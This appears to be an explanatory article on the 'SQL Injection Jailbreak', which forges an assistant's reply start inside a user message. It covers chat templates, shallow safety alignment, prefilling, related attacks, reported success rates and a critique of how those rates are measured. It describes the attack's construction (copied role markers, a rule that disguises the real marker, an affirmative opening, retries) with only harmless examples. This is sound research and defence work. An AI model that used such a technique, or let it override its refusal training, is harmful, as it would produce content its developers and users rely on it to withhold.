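# SQL Injection Jailbreak: placing a false start of the assistant's reply inside a user's message

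## How is a chatbot's prompt put together, and how does that resemble SQL injection?

SQL Injection Jailbreak (SIJ) is an attack on chatbots that run on large language models. The attacker writes a user message containing a copy of the marker that normally opens the chatbot's reply, followed by the first words of a compliant answer. If the imitation works, the model continues from those words as if it had generated them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China introduced the attack in *SQL Injection Jailbreak* in November 2024, and a revised version appeared in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2025. The name comes from SQL injection, a much older attack on databases in which text typed into a form runs as part of a command.

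SIJ is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers usually grade jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which they judge that the attack worked. This rate can depend heavily on how they judge success. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study of a closely related weakness, scored each response in two ways, by searching it for stock refusal phrases and by having a second model judge whether it was harmful. One of the study's attacks on the open model Vicuna succeeded 90.6% of the time by the first method and 40.4% by the second.

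### One sequence, five parts

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a token that signals the end or the text reaches a length limit.

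According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running language models, a chat model continues a sequence of tokens just as any other model of its type does. A fixed format called the chat template joins system text, user text and role markers into that single sequence, which makes it look like a chat. Developers fine-tune the model on conversations in this format, and the software then puts each new conversation into the same format.

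The template usually ends the prompt with the assistant marker, the text or tokens that mark the start of the model's reply. Hugging Face warns that without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The library also lets a developer write the beginning of the reply. In the guide's example, the developer supplies the opening characters of a piece of structured data, and the model completes it. The model has no separate record of who typed those characters. They count as part of the reply because they come after the assistant marker.

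Zhao and colleagues divide the whole exchange into five parts:

- the system prompt, $T_s$, which holds general instructions such as "be helpful and polite";
- the user prefix, $T_{up}$, which marks the start of the user's message;
- the user prompt, $T_u$, the message itself;
- the assistant prefix, $T_{ap}$, their name for the assistant marker;
- the response, $T_a$, which the model writes.

If the response consists of the tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and the plus sign means joining text end to end, the probability of that response is

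$$p(T_a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta\left(x_i \mid T_s + T_{up} + T_u + T_{ap} + x_{1:i-1}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model. Each new token depends on everything to its left. The user controls only $T_u$, and the model's owner sets the other three input parts. But $T_u$ sits in the middle of the same string as the rest, and the formula has no term for authorship. Jiang and colleagues put the weakness this way: the template is a rigid format that the model has to follow and the user does not. A user who knows the format can write text that looks like more of it. For open models that knowledge is easy to come by, since developers publish the template along with the model.

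### Plain words and reserved tokens

Templates use different kinds of markers. Vicuna, one of the five open models in the SIJ experiments, has the simplest kind, ordinary text. In the template from FastChat, the project that distributes Vicuna, each user message begins with "USER:" and each reply with "ASSISTANT:". Anyone can type those characters, and they become the same tokens whether they come from the template or a user. Only the end of a reply has a special marker, an end-of-sequence token that replaced the "###" used in an earlier version.

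Meta's Llama 3 marks roles with special tokens, which are reserved vocabulary items that ordinary text is not supposed to produce. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a pair of special tokens encloses the name of the role, another closes each message, and every prompt ends with a header for the assistant. Meta kept this conversation format for Llama 3.1, the version used in the SIJ experiments. Llama 4 still encloses its roles in special tokens, though Meta renamed the tokens.

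Of the other three models, DeepSeek's chat model marks the assistant's turn with a plain word and a colon, like Vicuna. Llama 2 and Mistral have no separate assistant marker. Their templates wrap the user's message in a pair of bracketed instruction tags, and Zhao and colleagues treat the closing tag as the assistant marker because whatever follows it is the reply.

The difference between words and reserved tokens matters because software can keep reserved tokens out of a user's text. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Microsoft's Phi-3 model. By default, the software converts the characters of its assistant marker into one reserved token, number 32001, even when they appear in a user's text. With a different setting, the same characters become six ordinary tokens, so a user's text can't produce the real marker. Hugging Face's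 library has had that setting since August 2023, but Willison notes that many programs fail to distinguish real markers from the same characters in user text. The setting can't protect Vicuna because its marker is an ordinary word.

### The password query

Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. SQL injection happens when a program pastes a user's input into a command and the database treats part of that input as code. It belongs to a wider class of flaws that arise when commands and data share a channel. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces these flaws back to payphones. A 2,600 Hz tone, sent on the same line as the voice, signaled that a caller had hung up, so a hobbyist known as Captain Crunch could get free calls by playing that tone into the handset with a toy whistle from a cereal box.

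Zhao and colleagues borrow a textbook case from Halfond, Viegas and Orso (2006), in *A Classification of SQL Injection Attacks and Countermeasures*. A website lets people change their passwords. To do so it builds a command with two conditions: the user name must match, and so must the old password. The attacker has registered under the name "admin" followed by a single quotation mark and two hyphens. When the attacker asks for a new password, the website pastes that name into the command:

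```
UPDATE users SET password='newpwd'
WHERE userName='admin'--' AND password='oldpwd'
```

The quotation mark inside the name closes the name early, so the database looks for a user called "admin". Two hyphens start a comment in SQL, so the database ignores everything after them, including the check on the old password. It then sets the administrator's password to whatever the attacker chose.

In SIJ the chat template plays the part of the half-written command. Suppose, harmlessly, that a user asks for a pancake recipe and adds a copy of the assistant marker, $T_{ap}'$, then the words "Sure, here is a recipe". Those last words are an affirmative opening, the first words of a reply that agrees to the request. The template then adds the real marker, and the model receives

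$$T_s + T_{up} + \left[\text{request} + T_{ap}' + \text{affirmative opening}\right] + T_{ap}$$

with the user's part in brackets. There are now two markers, and the real one comes too late for the attacker's purposes, since it announces a fresh reply after the forged one has begun. SIJ therefore includes wording meant to make the model take the real marker for an ordinary part of the answer. Zhao and colleagues call this "commenting out" the marker.

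| In the password query | In SIJ |
|---|---|
| The command with gaps for names and passwords | The chat template |
| The user name, which the attacker chooses | The user prompt, $T_u$ |
| The quotation mark that closes the name early | The copied marker, after which the user's message looks finished |
| The comment sign | The wording that makes the model likelier to disregard the real marker |
| The condition on the old password | The real assistant marker, $T_{ap}$ |
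| The shortened command, which the database carries out | The affirmative opening, which the model continues |

The analogy is weakest at the condition on the old password. That condition is a security check, which the SQL injection removes, whereas the assistant marker is not a check. Refusals come from the model's training. SIJ changes the text from which the model predicts its next word, but leaves that training in place.

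Zhao and colleagues also call the password trick a "second-order injection", a term that is accurate for the database case but fits their own attack poorly. In Halfond and colleagues' definition, the attacker plants an input that does nothing when it first arrives and takes effect when the system uses it later. In the password trick, the website properly escapes the quotation mark in the strange user name at registration, storing it as a harmless character. The damage comes only when another part of the program reads the name back and pastes it into a new command. Such attacks are hard to catch because a developer may have cleaned the input once and then assumed it was safe. By this definition SIJ is a first-order injection, because the message enters the template and the model processes it in the same request.

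SIJ does take the comment sign from the example, but other kinds of SQL injection use it too. Halfond and colleagues show the same two hyphens in an ordinary login attack, where the attacker types a condition that is always true into the name field and immediately comments out the password check. That attack would have been a closer model for SIJ. Text hidden in a web page or a CV for a language model to read later resembles second-order injection more closely than SIJ does.

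### Rules and probabilities

A database is programmed to ignore anything that follows the comment sign, two hyphens, on the same line. According to *Lexical Structure*, part of the manual for the PostgreSQL database, a comment is not a token and is equivalent to blank space. A language model has no equivalent operation. In the SIJ prompt, the real marker remains next to the place where the model begins to write, and it enters the calculation of every token that follows. The attacker's wording can only make the model more likely to continue the forged reply. The same SIJ prompt may therefore work on one model and fail on another, whereas the forged user name works on any program that builds its command in this way.

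The fix for SQL injection, the parameterized query (or prepared statement), relies on the same rules. The program sends the command and the user's values to the database separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before filling in the values, so it treats the attacker's input as a user name and searches for that exact name, hyphens included. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that this works because SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no grammar that would allow this, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper's table of injection flaws since the 1990s lists fixes for buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, but marks the entry for language models "open".

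The UK's National Cyber Security Centre went further in December 2025 and called the comparison dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, discusses prompt injection, in which an application combines its own instructions with untrusted content and the model follows instructions hidden in that content. David C argues that a database engine executes instructions and stores or looks up data, whereas inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prioritize instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Prompt injection may therefore never be fixed as completely as parameterized queries fixed SQL injection, and developers who expect such a fix will build systems that depend on it. David C prefers to call a model an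 "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges, and advises developers to limit what the system can do after an attack succeeds.

Chen and colleagues distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak sets a user against the company that provides the model, while prompt injection adds an application developer whose instructions the attacker wants to override. The agency's premise applies to both because, either way, the model reads a single sequence with no enforced boundary inside it.

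There is a good case for SIJ's name even so, because SIJ imitates a delimiter. The template defines the role markers, the software inserts them at known places, and the model's training gives them a fixed function. A forged assistant marker is therefore much closer to a forged quotation mark than is a hidden sentence in a CV telling a model to approve the candidate. That sentence is plain language, with no character for a program to strip out or escape. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the same comparison before SIJ appeared. In remarks that Willison quotes, he said that software that converts special tokens in a user's text into the real thing creates weaknesses "equivalent to SQL injection attacks". Ding (2025), in *Token Injection*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, demonstrated a nearly exact parallel. A single text-only request containing image markers crashed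 the program that was running the model. The fault lay in conventional software that took a user's characters for control signals, so the attack did not need to persuade the model of anything.

The parameterized query also has a partial counterpart for this part of the problem. In StruQ, a system by Chen and colleagues, a front end accepts the developer's instructions and the outside data separately, marks the sections with reserved tokens, and deletes any copy of those tokens from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because deleting one copy can join the pieces of another. This fixed rule guarantees that an attacker cannot produce a real marker in the data.

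The guarantee covers only exact copies of the reserved tokens. Chen and colleagues also had to delete double hash marks, which partly worked as a substitute for one of those tokens. They found that slightly altered markers worked almost as often as the genuine ones against models without their special training. A model may therefore accept a nearly correct delimiter that a database would reject or ignore. The problem may also extend beyond markers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that when a passage's role tags and writing style point to different speakers, the style has more influence on which speaker the model identifies.

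## How can text in a user's message pass for the model's own reply?

Because the template adds the real assistant marker after the user's message, a model would normally start a fresh reply there. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues give SIJ three aims: the model should read the real marker as part of an answer already under way, take the earlier copy for the start of that answer, and continue the affirmative opening that follows the copy. They write the goal as

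$$\arg\max_{T_{bap},\,T_{ip}} \; p\left(T_{hc} \mid T_s + T_{up} + T_{hi} + T_{bap} + T_{ap}' + T_{ip} + T_{ap}\right)$$

where $T_s$, $T_{up}$ and $T_{ap}$ are the template's own parts, as before, and

- $T_{hi}$ is the harmful instruction;
- $T_{bap}$ is the text between that instruction and the copied marker;
- $T_{ap}'$ is the copied marker;
- $T_{ip}$ is the "inducement prefix", the paper's name for the affirmative opening;
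- $T_{hc}$ is the harmful content that would continue the opening.

The expression "arg max" means that the attacker looks for the $T_{bap}$ and $T_{ip}$ that make this continuation most probable. SIJ fills these two free places with a ready-made pattern and tries a few variations instead of solving the problem numerically. The attacker needs to know only the layout of the template and the text of the assistant marker. GCG, an older attack that Zhao and colleagues use for comparison, runs a numerical search. It repeatedly changes a string at the end of the request to raise the probability of an affirmative opening, which requires access to the model's internal parameters.

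### The parts of the message

A formatting rule follows the request and makes repeated assistant markers look like an expected part of the answer. A copied marker comes after the rule and is identical to the real one for all five open models. When the real marker appears, it fits the pattern, which is how SIJ "comments out" the real marker.

The affirmative opening comes next. Zhao and colleagues found that stock phrases such as "Sure, here is" were not enough to produce harmful output, so they had each target model write its own. They first used two existing jailbreaks to collect compliant answers from another model, Baichuan. Most of those answers began by agreeing, and some included an ethical or legal disclaimer. The researchers gave the target model ten such openings as examples and asked for one in the same style. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable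 next token. The researchers assumed that the model's most typical phrasing would also be the most effective.

The message ends with the number that begins a list. Language models often answer in numbered steps, and earlier research on models that read images found that adding such numbers to a picture helped jailbreak them.

The table below shows the whole sequence for a harmless request, where ◆ stands for the assistant marker. The last column shows how the model treats each piece if the forgery works.

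| Text | Symbol | Source | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, start of the user's turn | $T_s + T_{up}$ | Template | Before the question |
| "How do I make pancakes?" | $T_{hi}$ | User | Question |
| A rule about markers | $T_{bap}$ | User | Question |
| ◆ | $T_{ap}'$ | User | **Start of the reply** |
| "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" | $T_{ip}$ | User | Reply |
| "1." | $T_{ip}$, continued | User | Reply |
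| ◆ | $T_{ap}$ | Template | Reply, as one more marker in the pattern |
| "Whisk the flour and milk" | $T_a$ | Model | Reply |

The model generates only the last row, but its reply appears to have begun four rows earlier. If the forgery fails, the reply begins at the second ◆, and everything above it is an oddly written user message, which the model can refuse. In the pancake example, the difference hardly matters because the model would have given the recipe anyway.

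When the model refuses, the attack changes a setting in the rule and tries again. Zhao and colleagues count a request as a failure after seven unsuccessful rounds, so a recorded success means that at least one of up to seven prompts worked. They use greedy decoding here too, so retrying without changing the prompt should always produce the same reply.

Llama 3.1 poses an extra difficulty because its assistant marker begins with the same special token that ends a reply. A model that follows the rule and writes the marker may therefore cut its reply short. The paper describes a fix, which is to delete that token and feed the unfinished reply back to the model. This requires placing text after the real marker, where the attacker supposedly has no access. Zhao and colleagues left the fix out of their experiments to keep the comparison with other attacks fair.

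### Why the first words matter

Even a model that takes the forged opening for its own could still refuse at the next word. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why it often doesn't. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $h$ a harmful answer and $h_1$ the first token of that answer. The probability of the whole answer is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

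Training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor, the probability that the model begins to comply. The second factor, the probability that it continues a compliant answer once begun, can stay as high as it was.

Real models tend to take this shortcut. Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also compared the token-by-token predictions of safety-trained models on harmful answers with those of the same models before safety training, and found that the predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Forcing its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" was enough to cut that figure to 2.1%.

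Starting an answer on the model's behalf, which is called prefilling, can also lead it to produce harmful output. Llama 2 7B Chat did so in 42.1% of cases when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and in 57.0% with forty tokens. Qi and colleagues then trained the model further on 256 artificial examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The rates dropped to 2.8% and 4.5%. Because the researchers changed the depth of the training, the drop is good evidence that depth matters.

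Ordinary training data contain few examples of an assistant starting to help with a crime and then refusing, because people who write example answers have no reason to write one that way. When developers instead train a model by rewarding its own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the problem to the way models learn. A model tends to continue a reply in the direction it has started, which they call autoregressive consistency. After the words "I cannot", a base model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so training has little to correct there. If the base model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, they bound the gradient of its predictions by $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$,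 where $C$ is a constant. The gradient determines how much a training step changes the model, so as $\epsilon$ shrinks, learning concentrates on the first few tokens. The proof requires probabilities near 1, but the measured probabilities for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 level off at around 0.5, so Lyu and colleagues treat the measurements as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

They also show that a short harmful phrase inserted into a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusing, so the weakness isn't confined to the start of a reply. This fits SIJ better than an account based on first words alone does, since the forged opening comes before the point where the model begins to write. The attack depends on whether the model treats a compliant answer as already in progress.

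Two papers from 2026 are consistent with this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method does, and links this to better resistance to prefilling. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, although it cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper for this.

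### The real marker as an obstacle

Prefilled text comes after the real marker, while SIJ's opening comes before it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think this matters a lot. They first confirmed that prefilling still worked on newer models. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 took more tokens, but after 100 it refused less than 25% of the time.

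The researchers then inserted the assistant marker again in the middle of the harmful answer and let the model continue. Many models stopped and refused. Claude Sonnet 4 returned to a refusal rate above 95%, even with 500 tokens prefilled. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the inserted marker. The classifier distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy, much better than one that used the latest word of the answer. They argue that the model's judgment of harm becomes tied to the marker because refusals in training nearly always come right after it.

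An ordinary chat template adds a genuine assistant marker after the forged answer in an SIJ prompt has begun. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, such a marker prompted models to reconsider. Those experiments did not test SIJ, so the connection is an inference. It would explain why a copied marker and a friendly opening might not be enough, and why the attack includes a rule meant to make the real marker seem routine.

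### The gradient picture for Llama 2

Zhao and colleagues looked for direct evidence of the mechanism in one model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Its refusals usually begin with "I", which can take the form of two different token sequences. They added the probabilities of those two sequences to get a refusal score, $L_v$, and asked how sensitive that score was to each token in the prompt:

$$s_i = \left| \partial L_v / \partial v_i[x_i] \right|$$

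Here $v_i$ is a list with one entry per vocabulary token, all zero except $v_i[x_i]$, the entry for the token $x_i$, which is one. Zhao and colleagues summed these values over the tokens in each word, scaled the sums to add up to one, and colored the prompt accordingly. In two SIJ prompts built around the same request, the template's opening and closing tags and the list number had high scores. The prompt that succeeded had a refusal score of 0.0025. They conclude that this "may explain" the attack's success.

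The formula measures the sensitivity of a probability, although the paper calls the result attention. It also drops the sign, so a high score can't show whether a tag made refusal more likely or less. The score counts any reply that starts with "I", including a helpful one. Two prompts on one model are too few to establish a pattern. The paper also doesn't compare them with ordinary prompts, where the tags might well stand out too, because the model has seen them in every training conversation. Most importantly, a model can be sensitive to a marker without treating it as the start of a reply. A model that was only following an odd formatting rule would also be sensitive to the markers the rule mentions. Removing one component at a time is a better test of what each does.

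*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* measures more directly which role a model attributes text to. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags, including user and assistant, and trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to identify the role. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When applied to prompt injections, the probes showed that the model represented the injected text as belonging to the role it imitated. Applying the same method to an SIJ prompt could show whether the model represents the forged opening as the assistant's words.

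### Two attacks from June 2024

SIJ was not the first attack to pass off a user's text as the model's. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Context*, asked how to make a model mistake user input for its own output, and answered with a copied separator. If $x$ is the request, SEP the token that separates a user's text from the reply, and $O_x$ an affirmative opening, the attacker sends

$$x \circ \text{SEP} \circ O_x$$

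where the small circle joins the pieces. Used alone, this raised attack success rates by an average of 53.47 percentage points across five models. Added to GCG, it raised the average from 10.42% to 65.38%.

The template still adds a real separator after $O_x$, and Virtual Context has no component to deal with it. The results also leave some doubt about the mechanism. The templates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not public, so Zhou and colleagues used special tokens from the much older GPT-2 and could not confirm that they worked. Adding Virtual Context to GCG still raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 0% to 74.04%, although the reply matched the planted opening in only 6.73% of cases. An affirmative opening in the user's message may help even when the separator is wrong. In Qi and colleagues' prefilling tests, success rose with every added stretch of harmful answer, whereas harmful scores for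 Virtual Context on Llama 2 peaked at 4.17 with a 10-token opening and fell to 3.04 with a 30-token one. The two studies used different model sizes and measures, but the contrast suggests that a forged opening in a user's message isn't fully equivalent to a real one in the reply.

ChatBug, the study by Jiang and colleagues, includes an attack called message overflow, which avoids the trailing marker altogether. The attacker's text runs past the end of the user's message and past the assistant marker, so the sequence ends inside the reply. In the symbols used for SIJ, and leaving out the system prompt, it is

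$$T_{up} + \text{request} + T_{ap} + \text{affirmative opening}$$

with nothing after the opening. This is prefilling, and it requires control over the end of the sequence. Anyone who runs an open model has that control, and some commercial services offered it as a feature. A user typing into an ordinary chat window does not.

The study's other attack, format mismatch, leaves out the template's markers or replaces them with another model's. The table gives success rates on the 520 AdvBench requests, measured first by refusal matching and then by a moderator model.

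| ChatBug test | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.4% / 0.0% | 1.1% / 0.0% |
| Overflow, fixed opening | 46.0% / 36.4% | 92.1% / 84.2% |
| Overflow, opening tailored to the request | 32.5% / 20.8% | 98.3% / 93.5% |
| Overflow, openings from an uncensored model | 51.0% / 31.3% | 100.0% / 94.1% |
| Mismatch, no markers | 17.1% / 12.7% | 65.4% / 50.0% |
| Mismatch, OpenAI's template | 5.6% / 3.3% | 1.3% / 0.2% |

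The newer Llama 3 was far more vulnerable to a planted opening than Llama 2, even though both refused almost every plain request. Llama 2 resisted the fixed opening more than half the time even when the opening was placed in the real reply field, so an affirmative opening doesn't guarantee compliance. The mismatch results fit Zhang and colleagues' findings about the marker. Removing every marker weakened refusals considerably, while a foreign template with clear roles left most refusals intact.

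The third version of the SIJ paper called SIJ the first jailbreak to exploit the "external properties" of language models, meaning the way software assembles their prompts. The final version's abstract rightly drops that claim. The third version cites Virtual Context but argues that work on special tokens had not identified prompt construction as a vulnerability. That understates the work of Zhou and colleagues, whose stated purpose was to exploit the boundary between input and reply, and who urged developers to test for it. Jiang and colleagues had gone further and named the chat template as the source of the weakness. Karpathy had already made the comparison with SQL injection by August 2024.

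SIJ's main additions are the formatting rule and an opening that each target model writes itself. Unlike message overflow, SIJ works entirely from the user's message. It also tries to neutralize the marker that Virtual Context leaves in place.

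## How often did the attack succeed, and which part of it did the work?

Zhao and colleagues tested SIJ on five open models: Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek's chat model. Each has 7 or 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on one good graphics card. Early versions of the paper used only 50 harmful requests, but the final version used two much larger collections. AdvBench has 520 requests, mostly one-sentence demands for things like malware or fake news, and comes from the same 2023 project as GCG. Zhao and colleagues also used 300 requests from HEx-PHI, which covers uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit.

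The researchers counted successes in two ways. One searches the reply for phrases from a fixed list of refusals and counts a success if there are none. The other asks GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether the reply is harmful. A judge model also gives each reply a harmful score from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The phrase search can't tell a dangerous answer from nonsense, since neither contains a refusal. GPT-4o-mini evaluates the content of the answer, but its instructions define "harmful" loosely.

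GPT-4o-mini judged SIJ successful on 483 to 512 of AdvBench's 520 requests (92.88% to 98.46%), depending on the model attacked. The paper's abstract reports a success rate near 100% on both collections.

### Against four older attacks

Zhao and colleagues compared SIJ with four earlier jailbreaks, which work in quite different ways.

| Attack | What it does to the request | What the attacker needs |
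|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds a string found by numerical search, usually gibberish | The model's internal parameters |
| AutoDAN | Breeds readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, keeping those that make compliance likelier | The probabilities the model gives to a compliant answer |
| DeepInception | Asks for a story with several nested layers and puts the request inside it | Only a chat window |
| ReNeLLM | Has a language model reword the request and hide it in a task such as completing code | A chat window and a second model |
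| SIJ | Adds a forged start of the reply | The chat template |

SIJ's clearest advantage over GCG was speed. On Llama 2 it took 11.17 seconds per prompt, while GCG took 1,179 seconds (nearly twenty minutes). GCG's numerical search runs the model many times, whereas SIJ tries at most seven versions of its prompt.

As judged by GPT-4o-mini, ReNeLLM succeeded more often than the plain version of SIJ on three of the five models. ReNeLLM does not alter the template and relies entirely on the wording of an ordinary message, so on most of these models an attacker could do at least as well without knowing where the user's text ends and the reply begins. The paper also reports results for SIJ+, which produces six outputs for each request and keeps the most harmful one.

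### Five commercial models

Zhao and colleagues also attacked three OpenAI models and two from ByteDance's Doubao series, with 50 requests for each model. They measured success on these models by searching the replies for refusal phrases.

| Model | Success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 50 |
| Doubao-pro | 94% | 47 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 92% | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 41 |
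| GPT-4 | 70% | 35 |

The mean success rate is 87.6%. Each model's rate is rough because it comes from only 50 requests. A simple 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from about 57% to 83%, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini differ by six successes.

The harmful scores for those two models averaged only 3.26 and 3.18 out of 5, which could come from different mixtures of replies. If the averages include refusals, each rated 1, then the replies counted as successes averaged around 4, which is fairly harmful. The averages could equally reflect many evasive or diluted answers that avoided the listed phrases. Having a judge model count the successes would separate these two cases better than the phrase search does.

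Zhao and colleagues altered the copied marker when testing the commercial models, so these tests provide little evidence of how a model reacts to an exact copy of its own delimiter. As with Virtual Context's borrowed separators, the models may have accepted an approximate marker, or the affirmative opening may have worked without one.

### Taking the attack apart

To find out which parts of SIJ mattered, Zhao and colleagues ran an ablation, removing components and measuring how far the success rate fell. They appear to have used 50 requests per model here too, since the reported percentages are round and one of them, 72%, isn't a whole number of requests out of 520.

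| Removed | Effect on the average success rate |
|---|---|
| Formatting rule and copied marker | Fell to 93.2% |
| Affirmative opening | Fell by 36.8 percentage points |
| Affirmative opening and list number | Fell by 61.6 points according to the text, 60 according to the table |

The drop in the harmful score in the last case also differs between the paper's text (1.936) and its table (2.26). Neither discrepancy changes the order of the results.

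SIJ resembles SQL injection because of its formatting rule and copied marker. Without them, the attack still worked 93.2% of the time on average, so they can have added at most 6.8 points. Llama 2, where the success rate fell from 100% to 72%, accounts for 5.6 of those points. On the other four models, the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time on average.

In the password query, by contrast, removing the quotation mark and the comment sign would stop the attack completely. If the ablation removed what it appears to have removed, most of these models didn't need a forged boundary to continue a planted opening. SIJ would then work mainly by planting an affirmative opening, with the injection adding some help against the model that resisted best.

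The effect of the list number supports this reading. After the opening was removed, removing the number too lowered the success rate by another 23 to 25 points. A number that begins a list makes the text look like an answer in progress, even though it is neither a role marker nor a promise to answer. That fits Lyu and colleagues' account, in which a model tends to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken.

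However, the ablation may not have removed the marker entirely. In the full attack, the affirmative opening also contains copies of the assistant marker, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers deleted those along with the one before it. If they didn't, the prompts still contained forged markers, and the 93.2% doesn't show what happens without them. The test without the opening has a similar problem, because deleting the opening would normally delete the markers inside it. Part of the 36.8-point fall may therefore be due to the missing markers.

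There is also a ceiling effect. With the opening in place, four of the models were so easy to jailbreak that the marker could hardly raise the success rate, so it may have been redundant on them rather than ineffective. Llama 2 is more informative because it refuses nearly every plain request, and the rule and marker made a difference of 28 points on that model.

The reduced version of SIJ still succeeded 72% of the time on Llama 2, which is surprisingly high given that its opening was in the user's message. In the ChatBug study, openings placed in the same model's real reply field succeeded at most 51% of the time. The studies use different requests and wording, and SIJ allows several tries, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. But it suggests that SIJ's success depends on more than passing off the user's words as the model's. The retries may help, and so may having each model write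 its own opening. A model might also treat the opening as an instruction about how to begin.

A cleaner experiment would test the opening with and without markers inside it, and each version with and without the rule and marker in front. It would also include a prompt that asks the model in ordinary words to begin its answer with the same phrase, to show whether the forgery does anything that a plain instruction can't.

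### What the percentages count

A success rate near 100% sounds like a measurement of the model, but it also depends on how many chances the attack gets and who decides what counts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual definition as

$$\widehat{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

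Here $n$ is the number of requests, $q_i$ is one of them, and $y_{it}$ is the model's reply on attempt $t$. $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success. $K_i$ is the number of attempts at that request, up to a limit of $K$. The formula gives full credit for a request if any attempt works. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

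$$1-(1-p)^K$$

SIJ allows up to seven rounds. With $p = 0.3$ and $K = 7$, the formula gives about 92%, so an attack that fails on 70% of individual attempts could still have a reported success rate above 90%. SIJ's attempts aren't independent, because each one changes a setting in the same prompt. Its success rate per attempt might be much higher than 30%, but we can't tell from the final percentage alone.

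A real attacker can retry, so retries are a legitimate part of an attack, but comparing an attack that uses them with a single plain request is unfair. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2, one of SIJ's targets, with no jailbreak. On a single try, none succeeded. They then asked for 100 replies to each request at the default randomness setting of Ollama, a popular program for running open models. At least one reply succeeded for every request by keyword search, for 50% of requests by a stricter judge, and for about 42% by the researchers' own informal reading. Some of the replies that passed the keyword search were incoherent text containing words from the request.

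Their stricter judge was Qwen3-30B, an open model that followed the instructions of an existing rubric called StrongREJECT. It decides whether the reply refuses ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

and a reply has to score above 0.5 to count. A merely middling answer, with 3 for each rating, scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

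Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3-8B. They didn't test SIJ, but they did test three of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues compared it with. The table gives success rates on the two models that both studies used, first by keyword search and then by the rubric.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% / 0% | 30% / 24% |
| GCG | 34% / 18% | 90% / 34% |
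| AutoDAN | 4% / 0% | 100% / 64% |
| DeepInception | 48% / 30% | 78% / 32% |

GCG scores much higher than DeepInception on Vicuna by keywords, but the two are almost level by the rubric. Over all eight attacks and three models, the mean success rate was 68.3% by keywords and 26.8% by the rubric. The gap was largest for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Guarani. It had the highest average of the eight by keywords, 96.0%, and the lowest by the rubric, 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 replies selected for inspection were just translations of the request back into English.

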